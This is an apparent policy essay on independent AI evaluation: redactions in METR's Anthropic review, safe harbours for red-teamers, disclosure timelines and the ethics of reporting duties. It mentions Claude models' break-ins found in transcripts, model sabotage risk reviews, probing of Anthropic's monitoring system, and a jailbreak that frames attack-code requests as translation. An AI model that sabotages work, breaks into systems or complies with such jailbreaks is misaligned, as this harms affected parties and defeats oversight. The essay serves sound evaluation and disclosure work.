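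Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

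Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster and so worsen the risks that concerned METR.

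The safety argument for redactions is stronger than the usual argument about trade secrets, because the secret itself might be dangerous. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and had a strong commercial reason to hide its best methods. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions they would have accepted on safety grounds alone.

The gap is a particular problem because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of it, so some readers would presumably have reached a different conclusion from METR's if they had seen it.

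METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August risk report. In public, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

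Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it did not show how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. That view would have been much harder to reach from the public report alone, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

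Some weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views rather than rely on an assessor's verdict. In Cotra's view, these scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

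She gives three reasons. AI companies find it hard to share details with competitors privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from faster progress and may want a different balance between safety and speed. And if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

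The first reason conflicts most directly with McCandlish's argument, since both concern what rivals would do with the information. Both may be right, but about different material. Competitors could become safer by learning how a company trains its monitors, and faster by learning how it doubled its research speed. A contract could treat these two kinds of information differently, but Anthropic's broad right to redact any non-public information covered both.

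Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. For example, METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. She thought a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers of the November report were much less able to interpret its evidence.

Anthropic has offered METR better terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the withheld information.

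Other assessors get less access, under tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, which is for narrow investigations, evaluators need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

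### Findings that change or arrive late

An assessor who changes a draft after hearing from a developer may be correcting a mistake or softening a criticism. Readers who see only the final text usually can't tell which. According to METR's Lucas Sato, OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 report removed details without changing the report's conclusions, but the public has no earlier draft to compare with the final version.

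The developer's own report can change too. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents during METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, which means a model deliberately harming the work it has been given. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. If an assessor persuades a developer to repair a weak argument before publication, the final report improves, but the public may never learn that the developer had been ready to rely on the weak argument.

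In 2026 METR found a good way to disclose its findings on a developer's original report even when the developer revises it. In March METR (2026) published separate reviews of the sabotage report that Anthropic had issued for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February and of a revised text it received on 3 March, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed. In May METR (2026) did the same for a report on the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic's models automated AI research. Its original review found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version.

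Readers of those reviews could see the criticism, the company's response and METR's opinion of the response. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did not use its influence to hide unfavourable judgements, but it doesn't show what would happen to a judgement that threatened a product launch.

Delay is harder to measure because nobody publishes the dates on which an assessor finished a draft and the developer approved it. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October and concerned the risk as of July, but part of that gap was the time Anthropic took to write its report, and part was METR's own work. For the acceleration study, METR was still receiving data in late October and published on 5 November, even though Anthropic had much to redact, so a company can evidently review a long report quickly if it wants to.

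If every assessor published those two dates, outsiders could measure the delay that review causes. It would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets.

### Cases where sharing led to a repair

Sharing information with an assessor has helped developers find and fix problems. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that was missing from a July search. That search had found three break-ins by Claude models.

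Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened about three months before the earliest incident Anthropic had known about. The company notified the affected parties and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

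Anthropic found its own mistake before METR had reported anything to it, because it had to prepare the material for an outsider. A requirement that researchers report their findings would not have produced this benefit, though a requirement that the developer hand over records might have.

In a more conventional case, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched by August. The company needed to know about the flaws, and keeping the details private while it worked on them was sensible.

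None of these cases isolates the effect of a reporting duty. The purpose of METR's work is to tell companies what it finds, so it would presumably have reported the same flaws without a clause. A duty might instead change the behaviour of independent researchers who would otherwise have published first or told nobody, but least is known about this group. Researchers have mostly complained about suspension, poor access and secrecy.

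OpenAI's security bounty requires researchers to report their findings and its early access programme did not, but the two schemes differ in too many other ways for a useful comparison. A developer could learn much more by running one grant programme and imposing a reporting duty on a random half of the recipients. It could then compare how many findings each group reported, how many each group published, and how quickly the developer fixed them.

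## Safe harbours and reporting through third parties

A developer can learn about a safety finding promptly without controlling when the public learns about it. Most designs that allow this combine coordinated disclosure with a promise from the developer not to sue researchers or close their accounts. Some also take decisions away from the developer, for example by letting a university choose who gets access. Developers have adopted some of the promises, but in most cases they still choose which researchers get access.

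### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI developers to promise researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts. The co-authors included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no circumvention claim under section 1201, and waive any usage rules that forbade the research. The waiver would protect researchers from rules like OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she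 had acted in good faith.

In return, the researcher would test only the systems the policy covered, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, and for longer if releasing them would break the law. These terms require her to report flaws and delay publication, but they don't give the developer a right to approve what she publishes, because the delay is set before anyone knows how embarrassing the finding will be.

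A company could still avoid keeping its promise by deciding that a researcher had acted in bad faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved the right to make that judgement alone. Longpre and colleagues thought removing this discretion was the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They wanted protection to depend on what a researcher had done, regardless of whether the company had approved her beforehand. A researcher unknown to the company would be protected if she extracted malware and reported it, but not if she sold it.

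A company's promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any reason, so a researcher who tests whether an image model will produce them could commit a crime even if the developer welcomes the test. Only governments can remove that risk, and Longpre and colleagues asked them to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

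Protecting accounts is harder, because a developer has to distinguish red teamers from attackers who send the same prompts. Under the 2024 proposal, universities, nonprofits or a government programme would do some of that work. Each organisation would authorise researchers and get its own API keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to the organisation that had authorised the user. The University of Michigan had already acted as a trusted intermediary for outside research on Meta's social media data.

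A developer could undermine this arrangement by picking a few friendly universities and leaving out its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, to help choose the partners. Their design would also make each organisation responsible for misuse under its keys, so a nervous university lawyer might refuse a jailbreak study that the developer would have allowed.

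Under the proposal, developers unwilling to share the decision could instead offer researchers a fair appeal. A researcher would register her plan in advance, including her API key, her institution and the forbidden topics she intended to test. If the developer's systems flagged her account, staff would check whether she belonged to a recognised institution, whether her prompts matched the plan, and whether she had published any flaws without advance notice. If they suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

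This would help a doctoral student more than an independent artist like Southen, who might fail the institutional check. Registration would also tell the developer in advance what a researcher planned to test, which could give the company time to prepare. A university could avoid this by holding the plan and releasing it only if the developer flagged the researcher's account.

### What developers have adopted

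OpenAI widened its safe harbour in January 2024 after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already permitted adversarial attacks on its API, but it required researchers to report any harmful output immediately and to use that output only to document the results responsibly. Cohere's approach seems better than OpenAI's conflicting policies because it made both the permission to test and the duty to report clear.

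A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and they urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. The EU's code has since added a promise not to retaliate, but it probably covers only evaluators a company has accepted.

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made text for the companies whose bug bounties and disclosure programmes it hosts. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour was meant to build on earlier efforts such as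 the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. It goes further than that policy by covering tests of a model's behaviour and ways around its safeguards, even when they don't count as conventional security research.

According to HackerOne's *Safe harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it should not withdraw protection retroactively. Protection should also apply before the researcher submits a report or accepts any terms. OpenAI's bounty, by contrast, protects only researchers who follow its rules.

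HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research is optional, though its older one for conventional security is on by default. HackerOne lists Anthropic among the companies that trust its services, but this doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so a company could display the badge while leaving its most important model out of scope.

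The commitments HackerOne describes also don't include a promise to keep accounts open or a date after which a researcher may publish. A company could probably adopt the safe harbour and keep the right to approve publication. The safe harbour would still be worth having because it removes much of the legal risk.

### Flaw reports and a shared coordinator

A safe harbour protects a researcher who reports a flaw, but somebody still has to understand the report and get it to the right people. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on these problems. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that the speakers broadly agreed on the need for legal protection, more standardised evaluation and better coordination. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran Humane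 Intelligence, warned that lessons from software security only partly apply to AI. AI systems behave probabilistically, so it is harder to say exactly what has gone wrong and why.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) develops these ideas and proposes three changes. Researchers would submit standard flaw reports and follow shared rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour. The industry would build a way to distribute each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

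The standard report is the easiest of these changes to make. A developer can learn very little from a screenshot of one alarming answer. They learn much more if the researcher states that a prompt worked in 34 of 100 attempts on a named version of the model, and gives the settings and the date. A form with fields for these details would also help researchers decide whether a result was solid enough to report, and the dated record would reduce disputes over when an embargo began.

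A broad disclosure programme costs more because staff have to read every report, including many near-identical jailbreaks from automated tests. A company that accepts everything may take weeks to find an important report. It could reduce the work by asking researchers to group similar attacks and state how often each works, but it would still need staff who can reproduce the results. It would not have to pay for every report, since many researchers mainly want the flaw fixed and permission to publish.

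Distributing reports to every affected developer is the most ambitious change and probably the most valuable. Today a researcher who finds a prompt that defeats four companies' models may have to report it to each company separately, under four sets of rules. A coordinator could take one report, send it to all four developers and set a common publication date, much as CERT/CC does for software. It could also warn businesses that build on the models, without giving them the prompt.

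Such a coordinator would hold unfixed attacks on many models at once, which would make it an attractive target. Even a careful organisation can have security problems, and METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. A coordinator could limit the damage from a breach by keeping only a description of each flaw and letting researchers send the working prompts directly to developers through encrypted channels. This would be slower, and the coordinator could not check whether a repair worked.

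### The AEF-1 standard for evaluators

Hired assessors and independent researchers need different kinds of protection, because hired assessors have already agreed to work with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, tried to set common minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. It announced a new standard at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard, AEF-1, as covering independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to the standard.

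A small assessor can cite a shared standard when a developer offers worse terms. If several assessors refuse terms below the standard, the developer can't simply hire the most compliant one. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check whether an assessor meets it while contracts stay private. When Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to the evaluation projects they studied, it fitted imperfectly, and some of the contract terms they needed were undisclosed.

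*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose that a developer's competitor owns them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. In one of Bak-Coleman's invented examples, an evaluator's sister works for the company he is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose both the job and any future invitation if his report were unflattering.

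The employment loopholes look fixable. The forum could require evaluators to disclose job offers and to wait a year or two before assessing a former employer. Bak-Coleman's point about future invitations is harder to answer, because no standard for evaluators can make a developer invite a critical one back. Even an evaluator with full editorial control therefore has a reason to soften criticism.

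The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is more demanding in some respects. Its signatories, both forum members and others, want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers and to refuse payment that depends on what they find. They also want each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly assessor.

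*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* usefully proposes settling access rights before a review begins. An assessor would get the same access as the senior staff who do similar risk work inside the company. This would make it harder for the developer to close a database to the assessor once she found something worrying in it. The paper acknowledges that nobody can predict every kind of access an assessor will need, so she would still sometimes have to ask for more.

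Developers have made vague promises to work with evaluators. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that the steps in the document were voluntary and that evaluators, without uniform rules, face a lopsided balance of power.

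Funding is part of that imbalance. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying mainly on donations and refusing any from employees of frontier developers. Few assessors could do the same, because few can attract donors on the scale of METR, which has about $71 million in funding commitments.

Two proposals would separate assessors' income from the developers they test. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. A common fund would stop any one company from threatening an assessor's budget, but the forum is the developers' industry body, so someone else should choose who gets the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that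 would fund and accredit assessors. If that body also assigned assessors to developers, it would answer Bak-Coleman's hardest objection, because critical assessors would no longer depend on the company to invite them back.

### Reporting to a government institute

A researcher could also send her finding to a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK's AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reporting only to that body makes sense mainly if the developer has ignored her or if the finding concerns the developer's own misconduct. Otherwise it delays a fix, since only the developer can change a model that runs on its servers. Reporting to both is usually better because it creates a dated record that the developer doesn't control and lets officials warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

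Government institutes have recommended that evaluators explain what they tested and how, but withhold details that would help people misuse a model, such as jailbreak methods and datasets about chemical or biological weapons. UK AISI summarises this approach in describing guidance by its Canadian counterpart. But officials at these institutes can also decide to publish nothing, and the US centre paused its public reports in June 2026.

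Little is public about what the institutes and developers have agreed on publication. When the US institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it said it would get access to major new models before and after their release and give the companies feedback on safety. The announcement left open who could decide what to publish. The UK institute said the same year that it aimed to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. That policy leaves unclear whether a developer can object to a result, and who decides if the institute disagrees.

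Some arrangements let developers withhold test results even from the government. The US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, as an outside evaluator. According to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, developers who have a model tested can choose whether the institute sees the results. The arrangement saves the government money, but a company with a bad result has a reason not to share it.

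The institutes also need developers to cooperate, and developers can refuse, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it declined to submit a model to AISI. An institute may therefore hesitate to publicise faults in a developer's earlier models if it wants early access to new ones. Governments also sometimes keep software flaws secret so that their intelligence agencies can exploit them, and might do the same with a prompt that makes a model write attack code.

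A researcher who reports to an institute should keep her right to publish. An assessor bound by a confidentiality clause should make sure her contract allows her to report, since American whistleblower laws protect outsiders only in some cases.

### One finding under four timetables

Suppose a researcher finds that a released model will write working attack code if the user presents the request as a translation exercise. She reports the failure to the model's developer on Monday 7 September 2026 and includes her prompts and results, so the starting date is clear. The date she could publish, ignoring public holidays, varies widely depending on her terms.

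| Terms | Earliest publication | What could change the date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 business days, the usual limit in the EU's code | Monday 19 October | The developer may delay longer if this is "exceptionally necessary" |
| 45 days, as under CERT/CC's policy | Thursday 22 October | CERT/CC may choose another date in unusual cases |
| 90 days, the usual period in the 2024 safe harbour proposal | Sunday 6 December | The two sides may agree on a different period in advance |
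| Approval right | No fixed date | The developer decides when, or whether, to consent |

The 30-day rule counts business days and the 45-day rule counts calendar days, so their deadlines fall only three days apart. The 90-day rule adds more than six weeks, which is harder to justify when the developer can repair the model on its own servers.

Under an approval right, the developer could consent on 8 September or still be considering her request the following summer. The delay would not breach the agreement unless a court found that the developer had acted in bad faith. Meanwhile, she couldn't tell customers when to expect the details.

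The fixed dates give the developer a reason to act. If it blocks the prompt by early October, the researcher can test the repair and report the result in her paper. If the repair fails, she can still publish on the agreed date, but she should give the working prompt only to researchers who need to check her work.

### When the flaw affects two other developers

Suppose the translation trick also works on models from two other companies, B and C. The researcher needs permission to test those models, and the original developer, A, can't give it. HackerOne's safe harbour, for example, covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If B offers no safe harbour of its own, she could lose her account with B for trying to find out whether its users are in danger. She might prefer to send B an untested warning, which its staff could check in a few minutes.

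If a developer's access terms include a confidentiality clause covering a researcher's results, they could prevent her from warning other affected developers. A well-drafted safe harbour would expressly let her warn those developers and a coordinator. The developer that gave her access might object that it doesn't want competitors to know its weaknesses, but her warning need not mention that developer.

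Suppose she has the necessary permissions, confirms the problem and reports it to B and C on Monday 21 September, two weeks after she told A. If each company gets its own 45 days, A's period ends on 22 October, and B's and C's end on 5 November. Publishing the trick on A's date would give B and C only 31 days to respond. Waiting for them would keep A's customers uninformed for another two weeks, and the wait could grow again if she found a fourth affected company.

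A coordinator could avoid much of this by contacting all three companies at once. If it received her report on 7 September and passed it on the same day, a single 45-day period would end for everyone on 22 October. Even if it spent a week checking the report first, the period would end on 29 October, which is earlier than she would manage alone. The coordinator might take much longer if it had too few staff or if the companies argued about whether they shared the same flaw.

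If she tested C's model under a contract that gave C the right to approve publication, C could keep her results about its model private indefinitely. She could publish her findings about A and B, but readers might wrongly assume that C's model was safe. A coordinator that had received only her original report about A, and had never signed C's terms, could ask C whether its model had the flaw and publish the answer, or report that C had not replied.

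C might also ask on 20 October for more time because its repair isn't ready. The coordinator could keep the prompt secret for another two weeks but let her publish the failure rates for A and B on the original date, so that their customers wouldn't have to wait for C.

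## The ethical arguments for and against requiring disclosure

Few people would dispute that a researcher who discovers that a model will help someone make a chemical weapon ought to tell its developer. People disagree about whether the developer may require her to promise in advance to report whatever she finds, and about what else it may demand. The arguments for a reporting duty are fairly strong if she only has to send what she has already found to someone who can fix the problem. They are weaker as arguments for making her delay publication, and they give almost no support to a developer's right to approve what she publishes.

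### Preventing harm

The simplest argument for disclosure is that someone who learns of a serious danger should warn the people able to reduce it, if she can do so without sacrificing much. The developer of a private model is often the only one who can change it, so a researcher who finds a serious danger in the model should tell the developer, whether or not she has signed an agreement to do so.

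Disclosure is urgently needed to prevent harm, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. They also think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests many developers' models before release.

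Researchers have adopted a similar duty among themselves. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises people who study language model security to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication, if possible, and to acknowledge this in the paper. If they can't, they should try to warn others affected by the flaw, decide whether to publish, and explain their reasoning. Under this duty, the researcher makes the final judgement and can publish early if waiting would do more harm, whereas a contract may give that judgement to the developer.

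The best reply is that a duty to warn makes sense only if the person warned is likely to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. A rule requiring him to report the jailbreak would not have required anyone at the company to read his email.

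Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and could flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

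The argument from harm prevention also implies that a researcher should warn every company whose model has the same flaw, since each of them can reduce the danger. Yet Anthropic's jailbreak bounty bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's biology bounty puts all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. A company can't consistently demand a report because lives are at stake and then forbid the researcher to warn a competitor's users. Anthropic accepted much the same point when it let its Project Glasswing partners share what they had found.

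### A fair return for access

A developer doesn't owe outsiders free credits, a helpful-only model or a desk in its office. If a researcher accepts one of these on terms she understands, it seems fair for her to give something back, and sharing a copy of her findings is a small burden. The developer may also be taking a risk. Reuters reported that AI companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, and that the parties had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work.

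But the developer already gets something in return, because outsiders make its safety work more believable. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for inviting assessors, along with protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation". Meta had a similar motive when it worked with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, observed more than 500 hours of the project's meetings. In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said he thought Meta's researchers wanted outside partners mainly because their own work would not otherwise seem credible. An approval right would undermine that benefit, since readers would have less reason to believe a favourable report.

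Reciprocity also concerns only the two parties to the exchange. A researcher can repay a developer with her time or a copy of her data. She has a much weaker justification for repaying it by staying silent about a fault in a hospital's chatbot, because the harm falls on patients, who received none of the credits.

### Responsibility for the model

People reasonably hold a developer responsible for harm its model causes, but it can't correct faults it doesn't know about. Outside criticism can help it do better, as when assessors' comments led OpenAI to change its tests of gpt-oss. On this view, a researcher who criticises a company for a fault she never mentioned to it treats the company a little unfairly.

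However, a company may prefer not to know. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite this warning, suspect that the same fear makes some companies slow to acknowledge jailbreak reports. They have no direct evidence, but they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

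If they are right, the public has a better reason than the developer to want a reporting duty. A dated report makes it hard for a company to claim later that nobody told it about a flaw. But this is also an argument for requiring the company to acknowledge reports, keep them and explain what it did, since it would be odd to oblige researchers to report flaws while leaving the company free to discard the reports. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the developers, but he still finds that they dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetables for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

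### Consent when one company controls access

A developer can answer many objections by pointing out that the researcher agreed to its terms. The usual response is that an agreement justifies less when the person making it had no reasonable alternative. For example, only Anthropic can decide who tests an unreleased Claude model, and a researcher can't find out whether that model is safe by testing one of DeepSeek's. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

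A promise can still be binding when the person making it had no alternative. Someone who buys a ticket from the only railway in town still has to follow its luggage rules. Assessors such as METR also understand what they are signing, and a researcher who refuses usually loses a project, not her livelihood. But her signature doesn't seem to settle whether a term is fair, so the developer has to defend each term on its merits. A developer could probably defend a bare reporting duty, which most researchers would accept even if they had five developers to choose from, but probably not an approval right.

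The Meta project shows how much can depend on a company's permission even when it treats researchers well. The outside academics controlled the research design and the interpretation of the results, but Meta kept the raw data and could still refuse on privacy or legal grounds. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After the journal *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

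Wagner concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all", as Times Higher Education reported, although he also thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said instead that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". These views conflict less than they seem to, because Meta mostly let the academics work freely, but they had no way to make Meta keep doing so.

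### Unpaid work

Reporting a flaw properly can take days, because the researcher has to reproduce it, write it up, and perhaps answer questions from the company's engineers. The company is far richer than her university, and she may be about to criticise its conduct in public. Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model pays nothing. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when they may not get paid.

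This is a fair complaint about some programmes but a weak objection to reporting in general. The researcher would have done most of the work for her paper anyway, and the repair benefits the model's users as well as its developer. Emailing a finished result is a small favour, but if the developer wants her to retest three versions of a repair, it should pay her as it would pay a consultant.

Payment can make a researcher reluctant to offend the company. For this reason, the academics on the Meta project took no money from the company. They also declined to become temporary employees, which would have given them the raw data. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many countries could not afford to make the same choice, so a rule against payment would leave the work to well-funded institutions. Anthropic has argued that the lack of well-paid reporting channels is a risk, since someone with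 a valuable jailbreak might sell it on the black market. Paying for reports of flaws seems less corrupting than most payments, because it rewards researchers for reporting problems.

### The uses of early notice

A developer that hears about a finding before the public does can misuse the time by preparing its defence, fixing only the cases the researcher tested, or ending her access.

Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, before the election papers came out. Two of the lead academics, Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, objected strongly, and Meta waited. When the statement appeared, Wagner thought some of its claims went beyond what the papers showed. An embargo should therefore bind both sides, so that a developer can't brief journalists against a finding before the researcher is allowed to publish it.

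The risk that a developer will fix only the reported examples is greatest when researchers must disclose everything they have. UK AISI wants evaluators to share enough for a company to reduce a risk without revealing their full testing methods. A researcher with 200 successful prompts could describe the general weakness, send 50 of the prompts and keep the other 150 to test the repair. The developer might reasonably ask for more if the prompts produced nerve-agent recipes, but 50 should be enough for most flaws.

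A duty to report safety findings is fair only if the company promises not to punish researchers for what they report. Ending a researcher's access is the hardest abuse to prevent, since the company can always give another reason for it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute post on safe harbours, losing an account can also stop a researcher's unrelated work.

Notice also has benefits, mainly because researchers make mistakes. For example, Anthropic and METR both revised their texts on sabotage in 2025 after exchanging drafts. This is a good reason to give the developer a draft and a short time to respond, but not to let the response decide whether the paper appears.

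### Findings about the developer's own conduct

Some findings concern what a company did, such as skipping a safety test it claimed to have run. If the access terms let a researcher report this only to the company, the evidence goes only to the party with the strongest reason to hide it. Thirteen current and former AI company workers made this complaint about their own confidentiality agreements in a June 2024 open letter. According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, they wrote that the agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

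The literature on the ethics of whistleblowing is mostly about employees. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks why whistleblowing might be wrong without a good justification, and whether anyone can have a duty to do it when whistleblowers so often lose their jobs or go to prison. One common worry is that whistleblowing is disloyal. An outside researcher owes a developer much less loyalty than its staff do, so she has less to justify. If she signed a confidentiality clause, though, she still has to justify breaking that promise.

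Philosophers disagree about what could justify whistleblowing. On the harm-preventing view, a researcher may speak out if doing so helps prevent serious harm. According to Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis thinks the obligation to speak out usually comes from complicity, because most whistleblowers have taken part in the activity they expose. His view fits hired assessors well. If a developer cites an assessor's tests to support a safety claim that the assessor knows is false, her silence helps mislead people. Someone who merely bought an API account has no such involvement, though she may have other reasons to speak.

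Another problem is that evidence about conduct often comes from staff, who may be wary of sharing it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face hack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied punishing them for their views, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees now have a reason to be careful about talking to assessors.

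A broad reporting duty could make employees even more careful about talking to assessors. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people outside the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. A company has some reason to want this rule, since an employee may misunderstand a project or reveal a trade secret. But the rule also lets the company learn which employees have been talking to assessors. A duty to report should cover what the assessor found but not who told her.

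Developers can fairly object that apparent misconduct often has an innocent explanation, and that senior managers may not know what one team has done. These are reasons for telling the company as well as an outside authority, but not for telling the company alone.

### Whether reporting leads to control

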